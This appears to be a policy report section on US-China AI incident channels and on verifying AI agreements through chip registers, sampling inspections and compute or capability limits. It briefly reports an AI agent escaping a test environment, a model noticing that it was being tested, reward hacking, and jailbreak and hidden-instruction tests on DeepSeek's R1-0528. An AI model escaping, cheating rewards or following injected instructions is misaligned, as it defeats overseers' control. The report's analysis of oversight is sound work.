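After an incident involving an AI agent, investigators would want to know where the agent ran, who rented the servers, which account paid for them, and whether the agent called a closed model that keeps records of its users. OpenAI could search its logs for a closed model, but nobody has such logs for an open-weight model running on a private server. The split into national ecosystems makes tracing an agent harder because it leaves fewer records within reach of American investigators. American cloud companies know who their customers in Malaysia are, but as the November chip rule pushes Chinese developers toward other suppliers, the US government will have fewer records to search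 when China asks for help.

A useful rule would require the receiver to acknowledge the question within an hour and say within a day whether it recognized the servers or accounts. The rule could not force a government that had ordered the attack to answer truthfully. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the line to Moscow to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but the line offered no way to settle the accusation.

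Accusations may also make up much of the AI channel's traffic. AsiaOne reports that a day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. One Chinese expert whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that others could misread a malfunction as a deliberate attack, and suggests joint or parallel exercises with invented scenarios. The port case would suit such an exercise, since officials could learn how long an answer takes without revealing anything about a real system.

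### Warning systems between Cold War blocs

The hotline, the nuclear accident convention and the nuclear operators' association all connected countries whose industries were more separate than the American and Chinese AI industries are now. No American company owned a Soviet reactor or missile factory. These arrangements are good evidence that rivals can share warnings without commercial ties.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two governments opened a direct line the following August. It was a teleprinter link, which gave each side a written text and time to translate it, and operators tested it every hour. SecurityWeek notes that it involved no phones, despite its popular name, the "red telephone". In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson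 used the line to tell Moscow that American planes heading for the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken the planes for an intervention in the Arab–Israeli war.

The hotline worked because it was simple, constantly staffed and useful to both leaders, and neither had to reveal a weapon's design to use it. It also connected people who knew what their own forces were doing. But an AI incident usually begins inside a company, so the official who answers may have no information to share until the company's engineers provide it.

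The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was a response to the Soviet Union's failure to warn other countries about Chernobyl. Reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive contamination. The convention, adopted that September, obliges a state to report the time, place and nature of any accident that could send a significant amount of radiation across a border. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons voluntarily but are not required to, which let military powers join without exposing their arsenals.

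Foreign radiation detectors help enforce the convention because they can expose a state that doesn't report an accident. Enforcement is still imperfect. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear complex there was the source, and no state admitted responsibility. By contrast, an AI model can fail inside a company without leaving any trace abroad. The convention's threshold would also be hard to copy, because regulators can measure radiation at a border but have no comparable measure of a model's danger. An AI agreement could instead base the duty to report on observable events, such as unauthorized access to a foreign network or the theft of a model's weights.

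The convention covers warnings after an accident. In response to Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989 to learn from smaller failures. Its members, who include American, Russian and Chinese operators, send one another reports of equipment faults and human errors. Teams of engineers from other companies also visit each plant to review how it runs. WANO keeps the reviews confidential, so managers can admit weaknesses without making them public.

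Nuclear operators had a strong shared interest in preventing accidents, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against every plant. They also rarely competed with foreign operators for customers. AI companies share this interest less strongly and compete much more. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Moonshot of copying their models, so they would probably not let its engineers tour their laboratories. WANO has also not prevented every accident. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when a tsunami caused three reactors to melt down in 2011.

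All three of these arrangements lasted, and a study of failed hotlines might give a less hopeful picture. Each also followed a disaster or near-disaster that frightened both sides. Kelly and colleagues argue that governments should start regular talks before any crisis, whereas Cold War leaders usually started them late.

### Companies on one side only

A company that operates in both the United States and China can apply what it learns from an incident in one country to the other without any treaty. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Three weeks later it recalled 1.6 million cars in China over a similar problem. The same engineers could write the repair for both markets, and Chinese regulators did not need to ask the US government what had gone wrong.

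The leading chatbot developers have no such position. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse Chinese customers, and Chinese regulators have not approved their models for public use. Investors used to provide a smaller link. When a Benchmark partner sat on the board of Manus, an American would probably have heard about a serious failure of its agent. Manus's investors are now mostly Chinese, so an American customer harmed by such a failure would depend on what the company chose to disclose. Outbound screening removes this contact along with the money. The loss is limited because directors usually owe the company confidentiality and rarely learn technical details.

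Existing exchanges mostly run within one bloc. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, set up an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. All the participating companies were American at the time. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse that uses advanced AI to find and repair software flaws in American critical infrastructure (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). The Treasury helps run it in voluntary cooperation with industry. Its national purpose makes a Chinese member very unlikely, whatever its formal rules.

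Microsoft's experience shows why American companies hesitate to share information with Chinese firms. For years it gave security firms, including Chinese ones, early details of flaws in its products so that they could prepare defenses. Since 2021, Chinese law has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the government within 48 hours, and American officials fear that state hackers see the reports. In August 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software that it attributed partly to Chinese hackers, Microsoft stopped giving firms in countries with such rules working examples of how to exploit a flaw and began giving them written descriptions instead.

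Some computer emergency teams also still exchange information across borders. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association founded in 1990, has American and Chinese members, although it suspended Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions. Companies that build on the other country's open-weight models also have a reason to report defects to the models' developers. If Cursor found a dangerous defect in Kimi, it would want Moonshot to correct it in the next release.

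Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, said cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Flaws in shared open-source software would be a sensible start, because American and Chinese developers run many of the same tools and the fixes are public anyway. Ways of defeating a model's safeguards are much harder to share, since a description detailed enough for Moonshot to protect Kimi might also help someone attack Claude.

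## Verifying what the other side is doing

Verification means checking, without relying on the other side's word, that it is keeping an agreement. A government can check a warning about an AI incident against its own records, but an agreement to limit AI is harder to check because most of the evidence is inside the other country's data centers. The United States and China have not yet agreed on any limit precise enough to verify, so most verification methods are still proposals.

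Inspectors might want to check:

- a training run, meaning how much computation a developer used, on what data and with whose permission;
- a model's tested abilities, such as whether it can help someone make a pathogen more contagious;
- a model's use, for instance whether an army lets it choose targets.

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so it leaves physical traces. Testing a model's abilities requires access to the model. How a model is used is hardest to check, because anyone with the weights can copy them unnoticed and run them on a private server. Most researchers have therefore focused on verifying training.

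### The main methods

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out a scheme for checking training runs that later proposals build on. Chinchilla was a language model from the British laboratory DeepMind. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model that the chip is holding and records a short digital fingerprint of it.
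2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register that lists every chip and its owner. They check each chip's serial number, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
4. The developer produces the training record behind each fingerprint, and the two sides test whether that record would really have led to the same model.
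5. Inspectors use the record to work out how much computation the run took and whether it broke the rules.

Chips have to record a model's weights at random moments because a developer who knew the moments in advance could load a decoy model. A government that did not want foreigners in its data centers could send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site with their storage removed. Shavit could not find a simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips the developer let them monitor.

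Other methods need less cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) begins with what a state can learn on its own from satellites, energy use, hardware imports and financial records. These sources can reveal a large data center, but not what software runs in it, and a state that tries hard to hide its work may succeed. A split makes import records less useful, because they reveal little about a country that makes its own chips.

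Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the practical limit for detecting data centers by satellite at about 10 megawatts, the power that roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw. A data center of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. An automated classifier they cite found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the limit comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

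Data centers are also hard to identify from electricity records, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw nearly constant power day and night. The utility would have to share its records, and a rival government could forbid that.

Staff may know about a site that looks ordinary in satellite images. A 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, one of eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, combines registers, inspections and satellite images with interviews and whistleblower protection. Insiders can be valuable to inspectors. After Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected in August 1995, Iraq gave UN inspectors a large store of hidden documents. But most engineers are not in a position to defect, and someone on a secret project in either country could go to prison for answering an inspector frankly.

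*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) combines monitoring on the chip, monitoring outside it and checks that rely on people. The outside equipment includes sensors that measure physical signals and taps on the cables between chips. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared job and see whether the result matches.

The split makes this outside equipment more important. Monitoring on the chip depends on software that the chipmaker writes, and Shavit worried that a chipmaker might help a developer disable it. This is more likely with a Huawei chip in a Chinese data center than with an American one, since Beijing has power over both Huawei and the developer. But Beijing has already voiced suspicions about Nvidia's H20 chips. Neither government is likely to trust monitoring software from the other's companies, but engineers from both countries could build and examine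 a cable tap together.

### An illustration of inspecting by sample

Suppose an agreement forbids secret training runs of 10^26 operations, and a developer starts one anyway. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run needs about 32,000 chips for three months. These numbers are illustrative.

Suppose also that the country has 2 million registered chips. A randomly chosen chip has a 1.6 percent chance of having taken part in the run, and a 98.4 percent chance of not having done so. If inspectors check *n* chips, the chance that they miss the run completely is 0.984 multiplied by itself *n* times. That chance falls below 5 percent at 186 inspections. In general:

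*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *k*/*N*)

Here *p* is the desired probability of finding a participant, *k* is the number of chips in the run and *N* is the number of registered chips.

| Secret run over three months | Chips | Inspections for 95% probability | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | 186 | 32 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | about 1,900 | 3 megawatts |
| 5 × 10^24 (20 times smaller than the first) | 1,600 | about 3,700 | 1.6 megawatts |
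| 10^24 | 320 | about 19,000 | 0.3 megawatts |
| Any size, on unregistered chips | Any | No number is enough | Depends on size |

Inspection is manageable for large runs. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, one inspector could cover the first row, and about 15 could cover the run of 5 × 10^24 operations. He also estimated that it would take about 232 inspectors in a harder case, where they had to find a run of about 10^25 operations within a month and there were 10 million faster chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

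If a developer erased the evidence from half the chips in the largest run, inspectors would need to check 373 chips instead of 186. Spreading the run over six months would halve the number of chips needed, but inspectors who returned every quarter would have two opportunities to find one, and the combined probability would still be about 95 percent. Even a modest effort might deter some cheating, because checking 43 chips would give an even chance of finding the largest run.

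Sampling cannot detect a run on unregistered chips, because inspectors choose serial numbers from the register. They would have to find the data center by other means, which is easiest for the largest runs. The run of 10^26 operations would use about three times as much power as the satellite limit, but one 20 times smaller would fall far below it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner could hide even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 32,000 in the illustration.

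### One chip supply chain or two

A register of advanced chips is feasible because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the special memory the processors use. Officials could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data center. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations.

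Existing chips are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. That left 4.5 million, of which it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to reduce the number of unexplained chips to around a million, about 30 times the number required in the illustration. Each country would therefore have to declare its existing chips when it joined an agreement, and the other side would have to look for any it left out.

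A second supply chain makes a chip register less reliable. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC manufactures Huawei's processors, and neither company has to tell Washington how many it makes. China could keep its own register, and would need one to enforce any agreement on its companies, but American officials would have to trust the count or find a way to check it.

The secret run in the illustration needs only 1.6 percent of the 2 million chips, so it could be hidden if a factory slightly underreported its output or if inspectors could not estimate that output to within 2 percent. Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty at plants that process tonnes of plutonium, where an ordinary measurement error can amount to more than a bomb's worth.

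Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can yet hide a factory capable of making leading AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. Inspectors would therefore know where to look for a second supply chain outside American control. The main problem is getting permission to enter its factories, and three of the eight proposals would have inspectors go inside.

Washington learned a good deal about Chinese purchases from the shared supply chain, while Beijing had no comparable view of American data centers. The split therefore takes away an American advantage in checking on China but does much less to change China's ability to check on the United States. A treaty would have to give Beijing a count of the chips that Microsoft and Google own, including those TSMC made for them.

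Washington could test some methods now, while American companies still sell chips abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks on whether exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. Inspectors could check sites in person or by video, or ask a buyer at short notice to return a particular chip. Auditors could check how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. The paper suggests practice with export checks could prepare officials for a later AI agreement. As Chinese companies buy fewer American chips, these checks will cover a smaller part of China's computing power.

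### Compute as a weaker marker

Verification by counting chips works only if dangerous models need many of them, and this is becoming less true. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed within 10^26 operations, and argued that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. It adds that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for American laws to lower their threshold for large developers to 10^25. The US Treasury has already removed compute thresholds from its proposed outbound investment rule.

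Lowering the threshold in the illustration from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would require ten times as many inspections. A secret run above the lower threshold could also take place in a data center too small for satellites to identify reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Inspectors could easily check a limit of 10^27, but they would miss most of Anthropic's recent models. A limit of 10^24 would require around a hundred times as many inspections as a limit of 10^26.

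A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. The disclosure covered only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more. He guessed that even with recent gains in efficiency, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, a strong model that Anthropic released in June. That estimate is speculative, but he is right to focus on what dangerous abilities require. Inspectors need to know the least computation that produces a dangerous model, and they can't learn that from the amount a company typically uses.

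A country's total computing power may be a better marker than the size of any single run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and artificial training data use so much of it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among tasks such as serving customers, safety work and building stronger models. An independent auditor would check the figures, which would be possible even if no single run crossed a threshold. Companies would then limit the share that goes to building stronger models. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, though this forecast is very uncertain.

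Better algorithms also give negotiators a reason to limit research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers examining training runs on monitored chips for forbidden methods, and using software to search people's requests to AI models for signs of forbidden research. These checks depend on how many of the relevant chips the monitors cover. Searching scientists' requests would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and researchers in both countries would probably object even if their governments agreed.

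### Limits on capability

A limit on what models can do would avoid the problem of using compute as a marker. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on how capable their systems may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

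They suggest using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it a good candidate for one of several measures. Unlike compute, perplexity improves when a developer finds a better algorithm.

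Kaplan's main objection is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. According to his figures, reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 0.876 and its o3 had 0.902, so GPT-4.5 was the better predictor. But o3 scored higher on an index that combines many ability tests, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

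He also thinks companies could easily manipulate the score. A developer could change the last stage of pretraining to make its model look worse at predicting text without harming the finished product. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. A limit on pretraining alone might also push laboratories toward heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan offers early evidence that stronger pretraining may help with safety. Across four recent Claude models, scores for misbehavior in automated tests fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. The largest was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could partly explain its better score.

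Timing would be another problem for inspectors. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a model family improves as much in three months as it used to in about 21. An inspector who came once a year could miss several improvements that each deserved a review.

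Two rival countries would also need a common test. OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare its published figures directly with Anthropic's, and a Chinese laboratory couldn't reproduce them. A neutral body could keep a secret set of texts and run every model on it, but developers would have to give it access to their pretrained models. The body would also need evidence that each developer had submitted its best model. The chip fingerprints in Shavit's scheme could help, because they show which models a developer has trained. Counting chips would therefore remain useful even if the agreement limited what models can do.

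Kaplan proposes combining loss with tests of finished models and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. This could make the limits credible between American companies, but governments would face the trade-off between openness and security, because a Chinese evaluator inside OpenAI would learn far more than whether the company had kept to a limit.

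Recent pauses show how little outsiders can check now. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. Chinese officials have no direct way to confirm either statement. A satellite might show that a data center was running, but its chips could be serving customers rather than training a model. Only a record of what the chips had done could show that a particular training run had not happened.

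### Testing the rival's open-weight models

Open weights let governments check some of each other's models without permission. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American testers can download them and test the model on their own computers for as long as they like. They can also retrain it to remove its refusals, which gives a better idea of its underlying abilities than asking it questions through an app.

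The Commerce Department's testing center evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The center could run these tests without visiting Hangzhou or getting DeepSeek's permission, and this kind of access remained possible despite the chip controls and the fall in cross-border investment.

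These tests can check only released models, and any serious breach of an agreement would probably involve a model the company kept to itself. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had an unreleased model in November 2026 that scored 186.3 on its ability index, while its strongest released model scored 179.4. Downloaded weights also do not show how much computation or what data went into a model, though testers can sometimes find clues.

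Chinese researchers can test open-weight models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, but the strongest American models are closed to them. Washington can therefore learn more about the best Chinese models than Beijing can about the best American ones. If Beijing came to see this as a disadvantage, it could use its proposed export licenses for AI technology to stop open-weight releases.

Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to verify how people use it. A government can test a published model's ability to help with cyberattacks, but it can't know who has downloaded a copy or what they are doing with it. Downloading the model therefore wouldn't help a government verify compliance with an agreement that banned certain military uses.

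### Inspections between separate industries

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's weapons even though their industries were separate. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. For 13 years, inspectors checked what left the factory gates. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

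New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, used a system much like a chip register. Each missile and heavy bomber had its own identification number, and the two governments told each other when they moved one. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year to compare a sample of weapons with the list, and used satellites to look for weapons missing from it. Such access can end for political reasons. Inspections stopped during the 2020 pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

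Rivals have also developed verification methods together. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. It helped the two governments bring into force their 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Bucknall and colleagues also describe the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other. The observed country could inspect the plane and its cameras beforehand, or supply its own plane. A similar rule for AI could let Chinese engineers take apart an American monitoring device before anyone connected it to a Chinese data center.

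These cases are strong evidence that separate industries can still be inspected. Missiles are easier to check than chips, though, because a missile has one purpose, while the same chip can train a forbidden model or forecast the weather. Nuclear inspection is a closer comparison, since a uranium plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq visited only the sites the government had declared and missed a secret weapons program. The agency later introduced a voluntary agreement that gave its inspectors wider access.

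Biological weapons show how hard it can be to detect banned work in smaller facilities. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then built a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people and was hidden in ordinary-looking laboratories and drug factories. If dangerous AI models come to need only a few hundred chips, inspectors will face much the same problem, whether the chips came from Huawei or Nvidia.
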